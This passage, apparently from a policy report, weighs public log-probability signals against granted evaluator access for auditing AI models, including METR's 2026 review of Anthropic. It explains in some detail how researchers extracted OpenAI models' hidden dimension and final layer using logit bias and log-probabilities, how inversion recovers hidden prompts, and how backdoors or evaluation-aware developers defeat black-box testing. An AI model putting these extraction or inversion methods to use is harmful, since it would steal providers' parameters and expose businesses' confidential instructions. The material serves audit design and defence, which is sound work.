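Supporters answer that providers should disclose this information officially. Cai and colleagues ask for consistent log-probabilities and exact model versions, including any quantisation. In the Claude Code dispute, benvanik asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens so that users would not have to guess it from the length of a field. Providers have taken some steps of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, tells users when a less capable model has answered a request on certain sensitive subjects, according to obsecurus, while ChatGPT's users had to discover similar substitutions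 themselves.

This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original argument. An official signal is more durable than an accidental one, yet a provider that knows which number auditors watch can keep that number steady. A notice about which model answered also comes from the provider, so customers would still need an independent way to check it.

Critics can fairly add that these signals show little about safety. A shift in log-probabilities doesn't reveal whether a model has become more willing to help with a weapon, and none of the four cases exposed a dangerous ability. OpenAI even presented the ChatGPT router as a safety measure. In response, obsecurus argues that every safety test applies to a particular model, and customers can't confirm that they are still using that model. If an evaluator tests a model in March and the provider retrains it in June, the March results may no longer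 hold. A cheap signal could at least tell the evaluator when to test again. This use is modest but valuable, because full safety tests are too expensive to run every day.

The hardest objection to answer is that anyone can use a public signal, including attackers. Finlayson and colleagues admit that their method makes it easier to copy a model or reconstruct its hidden instructions, but they dismiss this too quickly on the grounds that both threats were "already known". They estimate that once someone has worked out a model's signature, getting a complete set of scores takes about 800 requests instead of 20,000. Attackers may start to use a known method once it takes a twenty-fifth of the requests. However, the copying campaigns of 2026 suggest that competitors get most of what they want from ordinary text, which supports the view that this signal adds little to the danger.

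Openness also allows scrutiny by people a company would probably not have chosen as examiners, such as the developer who spotted Kimi's name and the users who found the ChatGPT label, none of whom had special access. However, the argument that exposure does little harm has to hold for each signal separately. It is fairly strong for a model's hidden dimension, but it doesn't justify leaving packet sizes or shared caches exposed, because those leaks harm other customers.

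## The case for replacing leaks with granted access

Public signals reveal little about a model's safety, so supporters of granted access propose a trade. Providers would close these signals and in exchange give selected evaluators far more than any leak reveals: the model's parameters, internal states, and training records, as well as time with the staff who built it.

### What an auditor can't learn by asking questions

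In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access by how much of the system an auditor can reach. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, so the signal that Finlayson and colleagues defended is already a limited form of grey-box access. White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and the ability to train it further (fine-tuning). An auditor may also get what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers the code, training data, documents and results of the developer's own tests.

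Black-box testing can find faults but can't show that there are none. An auditor who tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one such prompt in 1,000. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could still fail hundreds of times daily. The estimate also doesn't cover prompts designed to cause trouble, or a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request.

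An auditor with the full model can replace much of this guesswork with calculation. Gradients show how small changes in the input or the internal state would change the output, and an auditor can use them to search for failures. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then transferring them.

Safety training may suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can look for such abilities before someone who steals the model, or a customer with access to a fine-tuning service, recovers them.

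Internal states might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that flatters its users' politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users for years without ruling out flattery. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal states which kind of user it was talking to, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. The argument is good in principle, but in practice a weak classifier could miss information that the model does use, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

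Outside reviewers can use documents and data to settle questions that they could not settle by prompting a model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records can also show why a developer made a risky choice and what it did after finding a problem in its own tests.

There is a strong case for giving some auditors more access. Removing public signals such as log-probabilities needs a separate justification, based on the harm they do, because an auditor who has the parameters loses nothing if the public can still see those signals.

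### Protecting the tests as well as the model

Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with keeping the developer's secrets safe during an audit. One of them, Ben Bucknall, later took up the evaluator's secrets as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a model owner $M$ and an evaluator $E$. Each has private information, $P_M$ and $P_E$, and each requires some information that the other holds, $R_M$ and $R_E$. They have a mutual privacy problem when

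$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

or, in words, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

An evaluator testing a model with secret questions about cyberattacks needs a version without safeguards to find out how dangerous the model can be. The owner has good reason to guard that version and wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to read the evaluator's requests, but these contain the secret questions. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it was trained on them. The questions may also be dangerous in themselves.

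Evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through the owner's servers, so they have to trust the owner not to keep their questions. Some companies offer a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. A developer could also cheat more easily than Volkswagen, whose cars had to recognise an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, because the developer usually knows when an evaluation is taking place.

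Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and passes each side only what it needs. This takes no new technology, but the owner has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography and secure hardware might eventually make that trust unnecessary.

Their most practical suggestion is that providers give evaluators log-probabilities under a contract that forbids using them to extract the model. If a model gives the right one-word answer 70% of the time, an evaluator who sees only text needs about 525 answers to estimate that figure with a standard error of two percentage points. With log-probabilities, one response is enough. A known organisation with a reputation to protect is also much more likely to honour a contract than a stranger with a fraudulent account is to follow terms of service.

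Model versions pose a harder problem, because a provider could submit one version for evaluation and serve another to customers. Bucknall and colleagues ask for identifiers that let evaluators match the two. An identifier can be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about the model, but evaluators still have to trust the provider to report it truthfully. Until someone can verify the match, even an evaluator who has examined every parameter needs an outside check on what customers receive, and public signals are currently one of the few candidates.

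### The forms on offer

Casper and colleagues propose research interfaces through which an auditor could run almost any analysis while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was a limited example. In another design, auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Neither design is simple to secure, because seeing some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a developer objects to a request. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the mock-model design requires the developer to read and approve the auditor's code, so it protects the developer's privacy but not the auditor's.

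Auditors could also work inside the developer's building. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, which has more serious secrets: the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Part of the obstacle may have been that developers were unwilling. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

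A more common arrangement is a short evaluation before a release. METR (2026) describes its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it received no payment. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview a member of staff, and gave METR ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Ordinary customers can't see that reasoning, so this is a small working example of what supporters propose, in which the provider hides a signal from the public but shows it to an evaluator. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

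Providers also run looser programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, for example, recruits people to support the company's own testing. Outside evaluators may get higher usage limits, free credits or custom fine-tuning, but Bucknall and colleagues found that evaluators' access still largely resembled a customer's.

Every outsider with privileged access is another possible source of leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that contracts and professional rules can reduce this risk to roughly that posed by employees, who may be the greater danger because rival developers regularly recruit them. Evaluators are still attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, and that it considered both incidents near misses. The key was for public models, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.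 Attackers would have reason to try harder against an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets.

### What the rules require

Companies granted most of the access described so far voluntarily. Bucknall and colleagues observe that this gives evaluators very little bargaining power, since a company that dislikes their terms can refuse. Lawmakers have begun to change this, but only one of the three main US state laws requires a regular outside audit.

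| Rule | Legal force | Outside checks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | External evaluators, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Law | No annual audit; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | No annual audit | In force from January 1, 2027 |
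| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual independent audit of large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | An outside auditor | By December 31, 2026 |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

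The European code comes closest to what Bucknall and colleagues want. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The code also provides for evaluators to see a model's reasoning and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. It bars companies from training on an evaluator's tests without permission, which protects the evaluator's interests, at least on paper.

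Anthropic described the White House pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

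The missing standards are a serious problem. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the profession has refined over decades. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An audit is therefore largely a matter of judgement, and outsiders can assess that judgement only if they can see the evidence.

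### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available test of granted access. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was developing AI and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Outsiders could not have learned this through a side channel, because much of the evidence concerned unreleased models and the company's own staff and computers.

Anthropic invited METR to do the work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. This was mostly what Casper and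 colleagues call outside-the-box access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk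 Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is an impressive result for granted access. An outside group read a company's private account, found that the public one was too reassuring, and published its view. METR had also used its access to criticise Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about model use was too small and its questions were too coarse.

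The public got the November conclusions without most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

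The gap matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR's main benchmark measure put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. At 1.1, Anthropic would have sped up only slightly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that it was unsure how to combine them, so a second team with the same material might well have reached a different number.

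Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the November assessment the way Narayanan and Kapoor checked the prime-number test, no matter how careful the assessment was.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish information isn't a reason to refuse to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

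Anthropic's worry is reasonable. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, spreading instructions for speeding it up is a bad idea, and each additional reader adds some risk. But Byrne's request fits the idea of granted access exactly, since it would show sensitive evidence to people with a duty to examine it, under confidentiality rules. If this works for a nonprofit that Anthropic selected, the company needs a better reason why it can't work for a committee it did not select.

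### Who chooses the auditor, and who is left out

By the definition used here, METR was not an independent auditor at Anthropic, because Anthropic chose it. Brinsa writes that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but these companies have given it access and computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations.

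In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. Gyges wrote this in September, before the assessment came out, and the criticism METR has published both before and since makes it hard to see it as a mouthpiece. The point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

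Bucknall and colleagues point to a legal alternative in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It lets a public authority, the European Commission, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They also warn that a badly drafted requirement could force companies to give evaluators access that endangers the model's security.

Control over publication has varied from one METR review to the next. Anthropic could veto publication of a review of another part of the August risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more cautiously, and the public might never hear of a review that a company had blocked. The November terms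 were better in this respect, since METR could at least report what was missing. Redaction can also be legitimate. METR (2025) examined the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found them justified on balance.

Granted access is also slow and scarce. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company, and METR published its view of the July models almost four months after the date it concerned. An evaluator can't repeat that every time a provider changes a model. Few organisations are qualified to do such work, and the companies often want the same ones.

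Most journalists and academics will never receive this access, and customers usually have a different question, which is whether they are getting the model they pay for. The state laws focus on the most serious risks and on companies that develop the most powerful models, so they largely leave out hosts such as Fireworks and Chutes. An evaluator working inside Anthropic would not see that one of these hosts had started serving a cheaper version of Llama.

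## Output probabilities: whether theft and audit need the same numbers

A customer could notice that a host had swapped Llama for a cheaper version by watching the model's log-probabilities, if the host returned them. Researchers have also used log-probabilities to copy a layer of OpenAI's models, which gives providers a reason to withhold log-probabilities from everyone. The strength of that reason depends on how many numbers each use requires, and the amounts are very different, at least when the auditor only wants to know whether a model has changed.

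### Why a model's scores fit in a small space

Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, whose length is the hidden dimension. The final layer, $W$, has one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the list into a logit for every token:

$$\ell = Wh$$

In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1, the hidden state $h$ is a single number. If $W = (2, 1, -1)$, a prompt that produces $h = 3$ gives the logits (6, 3, −3), and one that produces $h = -1$ gives (−2, −1, 1). The prompt changes only $h$, which multiplies $W$, so every output lies on one line in three-dimensional space, and no prompt can produce logits that are off that line, such as (6, 3, 0).

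Log-probabilities have the same gaps between them as logits. In this model the gap between the second and third tokens is always twice the gap between the first and second (6 and 3 for the first prompt, −2 and −1 for the other), so an outsider can still see that the gaps fall on a line.

With a hidden dimension of 2, the outputs would lie on a plane. In general, suppose someone collects the logits from many prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden lists, and

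$$\text{rank}(Q) \leq d$$

where $d$ is the hidden dimension and the rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs vary. A model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 uses only about 4% of the directions that its vocabulary would allow.

This reveals the model's width, because each output from a new prompt adds a direction until there are $d$ of them, and every later output is a combination of earlier ones. The position of the space also identifies the model. The outputs of a second toy model with $W = (1, 3, 0)$ also lie on a line, but it meets the first model's line only where all three tokens are equally likely. Any other output is enough to tell which of the two models produced it.

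### What it took to steal a layer

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models whose dimensions were public. For five, their estimate was within one of the true figure. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, but inspection showed that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

They then turned to OpenAI's models, with the company's approval. OpenAI confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

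| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the dimension of the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. Finlayson and colleagues published their guess of 4,096, which made the request less effective. Neither paper says whether the guess is right.

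An attacker can recover the final layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. In the toy model, for example, an outsider can't tell $W = (2, 1, -1)$ from $W = (4, 2, -2)$ with every $h$ half as large, since both give the same outputs. If GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and about 7 billion active parameters, as Finlayson and colleagues guess, the final layer contains only about 6% of those parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach earlier layers.

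So this was a real theft of a not very useful object.

Both teams relied on logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, as well as log-probabilities. OpenAI returned only a handful of log-probabilities per token, far fewer than the attack requires, and the researchers used logit bias to obtain the rest. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns.

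OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues put the increase at about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $410 with log-probabilities and about $16,000 without them, a fortyfold difference. Either increase would deter a student, but hardly a company that buys millions of dollars' worth of tokens for distillation.

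### Hidden prompts

Log-probabilities also reveal information about the text a model has just read. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that software can reconstruct the prompt from next-token probabilities. The likely victim is a business that puts confidential instructions before its customers' messages. The attacker has to see probabilities computed from the hidden text, so the method doesn't expose strangers' chats.

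Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues made the attack considerably stronger in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) by using the probabilities of up to 64 successive tokens instead of one. They trained their software on a collection of 2 million prompts and tested it on prompts it had not seen. With Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of them word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On programming requests from a different collection, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%.

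Those are the best results, and others are much weaker. On a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, the software recovered 13% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33% of prompts like those in training, 22% of programming prompts and 5% of conversation prompts. Businesses' standing instructions, the main target, were also much harder to recover. The software's guesses scored only 34 to 38 out of 100 for word overlap, or 44 to 51 after extra training on 50 examples.

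Withholding log-probabilities would not end this threat. A method that reads only the model's text recovered 21% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly. When Nazir and colleagues moved their software, without retraining it, to another company's model, the text-based method did better.

The comparison with auditing depends on how many scores the strong version needs. For each of many tokens, it needs roughly as many as the hidden dimension, about 4,600 by their estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No provider returns that many, so this attack also depends on logit bias, and Nazir and colleagues say that removing the setting would block it.

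An auditor might also have good reason to want to see hidden instructions. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. But an outsider can raise the alarm just by noticing that something has changed, without reading the new instructions.

### Watching for changes with twenty numbers

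Detecting a change in a model takes very little data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes sending a model the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers returned log-probabilities for between 5 and 20 tokens.

Because identical requests give slightly different values, the researchers compared averages. If token $i$ has an average log-probability of $a_i$ in one batch of answers and $b_i$ in the next, the distance between the batches is

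$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens recorded. Suppose two tokens average −0.4 and −1.2 on Monday and −0.9 and −0.6 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.5 and 0.6, so $S$ is 0.55. To judge whether a distance is larger than chance, the researchers mixed the two batches, split them again at random many times, and counted how often the random split gave a distance at least as large.

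They tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, some with large parts deleted and some with a single step of further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling altered versions from originals. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a comparison of the models' text scored 0.670.

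The confidence intervals for log-probabilities and the algebra questions, the two best methods, overlap, so log-probabilities may be only slightly more accurate. But using them to check a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text comparison. Log-probabilities also reliably detected the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's parameters, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth to be deleted and the text comparison needed half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes the parameters much less than ordinary training does.

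The researchers then followed 189 commercial endpoints (one model at one provider) every hour for over four months. They flagged a suspected change only when $S$ exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. Even with this high threshold, they flagged 37. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of observation. The other eight providers, most of them hosts of open models, had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint per year.

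No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of chips or software. But the pattern fits the suspicion that people who use open models through a host get less stability than they might expect.

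Hardly any of the auditor's data would help a thief. The same prompt produces the same $h$ each time, apart from noise, so a year of answers to "x" gives only one point in the model's output space, and at most a few dozen of that point's 100,000 coordinates. To count 4,096 directions, a thief needs more than 4,096 different prompts and the scores of more than 4,096 tokens for each, or about 17 million numbers in total. The auditor collects at most 175,200 numbers a year, and nearly all of them are repeats.

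A provider could hide a change by recognising the letter "x" and returning stored values. The auditor would then need longer and more varied prompts, which cost more. A provider can also set a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but not through its own API. The researchers give no reason for the change. The new minimum would have raised the yearly bill to about $1.70, still a trivial amount.

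### Proving which model answered

An auditor sometimes needs evidence as well as a warning. A customer, for example, may want to show that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a company has passed off an open model as its own. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues described can provide this evidence from any complete set of scores, even if the prompt is unknown. But it is easy to forge, because anyone who has mapped the model's output space can invent scores that lie inside it.

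Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found that the outputs of nearly all current models lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. An output can therefore lie in the right space and still miss the ellipse. The ellipse arises because these models scale $h$ to a standard length before the final layer. If the hidden dimension were 2, every $h$ would lie on a circle, and the final layer would stretch that circle into an ellipse. The same happens in real models, in thousands of dimensions.

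The researchers tested this on four open models and an earlier copy of one of them. They adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' spaces, so that the outputs would pass the older test. Each model's own outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than the other models' outputs were.

Forging this signature with known methods requires finding the ellipse, and the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension. For babbage-002, the outputs would cost about $1,056, compared with the $12 that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the final layer. They would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, followed by thousands of years of computing. That last figure is an extrapolation from far smaller models, and Finlayson and colleagues warn readers not to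 rely on it.

They imagine a law that makes providers deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. But somebody could stitch genuine outputs together into an answer the model never gave. A more basic problem for a provider worried about theft is that the check requires scores for thousands of tokens. If an interface supplies those scores, a thief can use the same numbers to recover the space that Carlini and colleagues mapped.

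A year later the group found a way to separate theft from audit, at least in principle. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) discards the scores and keeps only the order of the tokens. The toy model with $W = (2, 1, -1)$ ranks its tokens 1, 2, 3 when $h$ is positive and 3, 2, 1 when it is negative. It can never produce the other four orders. The toy model with $W = (1, 3, 0)$ produces only 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, so a single ranking can tell the two models apart. For a real vocabulary, the orders a model can produce are a tiny fraction of all possible orders.

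Complete rankings are also dangerous. Finlayson and colleagues used enough of them to recover an approximate copy of the final layer of Pythia 70M, a small open model, though the copy was too rough to forge the signature. Engineers had generally assumed that hiding the probabilities would prevent such recovery.

The idea still works because a shortened ranking stops being useful to a thief before it stops being useful to an auditor. The researchers compared Pythia 70M with a sibling trained on slightly different data. The order of the top 370 tokens was enough to rule out the sibling in half of 100 cases, but the list had to reach about 16,000 tokens before the stolen layer was closer to the real one than the sibling's layer was. A list of any length in between shows the signature and mostly hides the layer. In a single trial with Olmo 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 2,481 tokens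 distinguished the original from its fine-tuned version. The researchers suggest a list as long as the hidden dimension, which reveals the model's width but protects its parameters.

The compromise makes the audit somewhat less sensitive. Complete rankings changed after a single training step, but a list only as long as the hidden dimension would not reveal a change that small. The auditor also needs the final layer of the suspected model, so the method works only for open models and for leaked files alleged to be a private model. "Unforgeable" may also be too strong a word, since the proof shows that the hardest cases are intractable but does not establish how hard a typical case is.

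No provider is known to offer such a list. The 20 values that OpenAI returns are far too few, because many different models can produce the same short ranking.

### What the defences cost

Providers can protect the final layer in several ways, and most of them spare the simple check for changes.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost to developers who use the API | Effect on an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
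| Remove logit bias | Blocks the known attacks based on full scores | Can't favour or block chosen words | Loses the signature; can still track changes |
| Keep logit bias from affecting log-probabilities | Raises the cost 10 to 40 times | Small | Signature costs more; tracking is unaffected |
| Add noise | Makes the stolen layer less accurate | Less accurate scores | Can track changes if the noise stays fixed |
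| Round the values | Probably makes the stolen layer less accurate | Small | Can still see large changes |
| Return fewer values | Requires more requests | Fewer alternatives to inspect | Tracking works with five |
| Change the model's architecture | Leaves no small space to find | None directly | Loses the signature; can still track changes |
| Withhold log-probabilities | Leaves slower attacks through logit bias, if it remains | No measure of the model's confidence | Loses tracking and the signature |

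Removing logit bias is the most effective of the easy options, though some developers would lose a feature they use. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack and still let developers block words. That compromise looks weaker now because Finlayson and colleagues point out that an interface with such a list also exposes the ranking of tokens, and complete rankings are enough for an approximate theft.

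Noise affects thieves and auditors differently. Carlini and colleagues tested noise that stays the same whenever somebody repeats a prompt, so a thief can't remove it by averaging. This noise would barely affect an auditor who always sends "x", because it shifts yesterday's answers and today's by the same amount. But if the provider drew new noise, the auditor would see what looked like a new model. Fixed noise would also make it harder to compare a host's copy of Llama with a trusted one.

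None of the papers tests rounding of the returned values. Carlini and colleagues found that storing Llama 7B's parameters at lower precision made no meaningful difference to their attack, but that is not the same as rounding the outputs. For tracking, rounding to one decimal place moves each log-probability by at most 0.05, so it changes $S$ by at most 0.1, and the French team raised an alarm only when $S$ exceeded 1. A provider could probably round quite coarsely without hiding the changes the team flagged.

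*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives more direct evidence on returning fewer values. It reports nine suspected changes at Fireworks and two at Azure, although both returned only five log-probabilities per token.

Changing the architecture is the thorough solution, but it can make the model much larger. One proposal inserts a wider layer just before the output. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would add over 10 billion parameters, more than the guessed total for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding fake dimensions to a finished model takes fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. The false width would protect a provider's trade secret, but it would also mislead an auditor who used the width to check whether the provider had switched to a smaller model.

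### Who still returns log-probabilities

As of late 2026, OpenAI still returns log-probabilities for some of its models, but not for GPT-6 Astra. The most recent surveys of other providers are from 2025.

| Provider | Log-probabilities per token | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 on some models, none on GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 |
| xAI | 8 | Late 2025 |
| Google (Vertex AI) | 5 | March 2025 |
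| DeepSeek | 20 | March 2025 |
| Cohere | Only the chosen token | March 2025 |
| Anthropic | None | March 2025 |
| Mistral | None | March 2025 |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | None | March 2025 |

The March 2025 entries come from Cai and colleagues, and the xAI entry comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which also reports that 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

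These surveys don't fully agree with other work. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) call OpenAI the only major commercial provider that gives access to log-probabilities, but at about that time the French team was receiving eight values from every available xAI model. The most likely explanation is that the ellipse requires scores for tokens the user chooses, not just the top eight. Cai and colleagues list Nebius as returning no log-probabilities, but the French team tracked 36 endpoints there later in the year, so access can evidently widen as well as narrow.

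Access to token probabilities is still generally shrinking. By June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described it as "increasingly rare". The decline is presumably a response to attacks like those above. The 2025 entries may be out of date, so anyone planning an audit would need to check them.

### How much less an auditor can manage with

An auditor needs about five log-probabilities for one token of one prompt, collected every hour, to detect that a model has changed. A provider could offer only these values, without logit bias, and none of the published attacks on the final layer would work. Restricting the values to the first token of each answer would also make them almost useless for distillation, which benefits from probabilities throughout the text. The 2024 theft is therefore a much stronger reason to remove or restrict logit bias than to remove log-probabilities.

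To check that a host is really serving Llama, an auditor needs little more than this from the host, plus a trusted copy of the model to compare with. Differences in chips and software add noise to the comparison. More numbers would help with that noise only up to a point, and it might help more if the host disclosed its hardware and settings.

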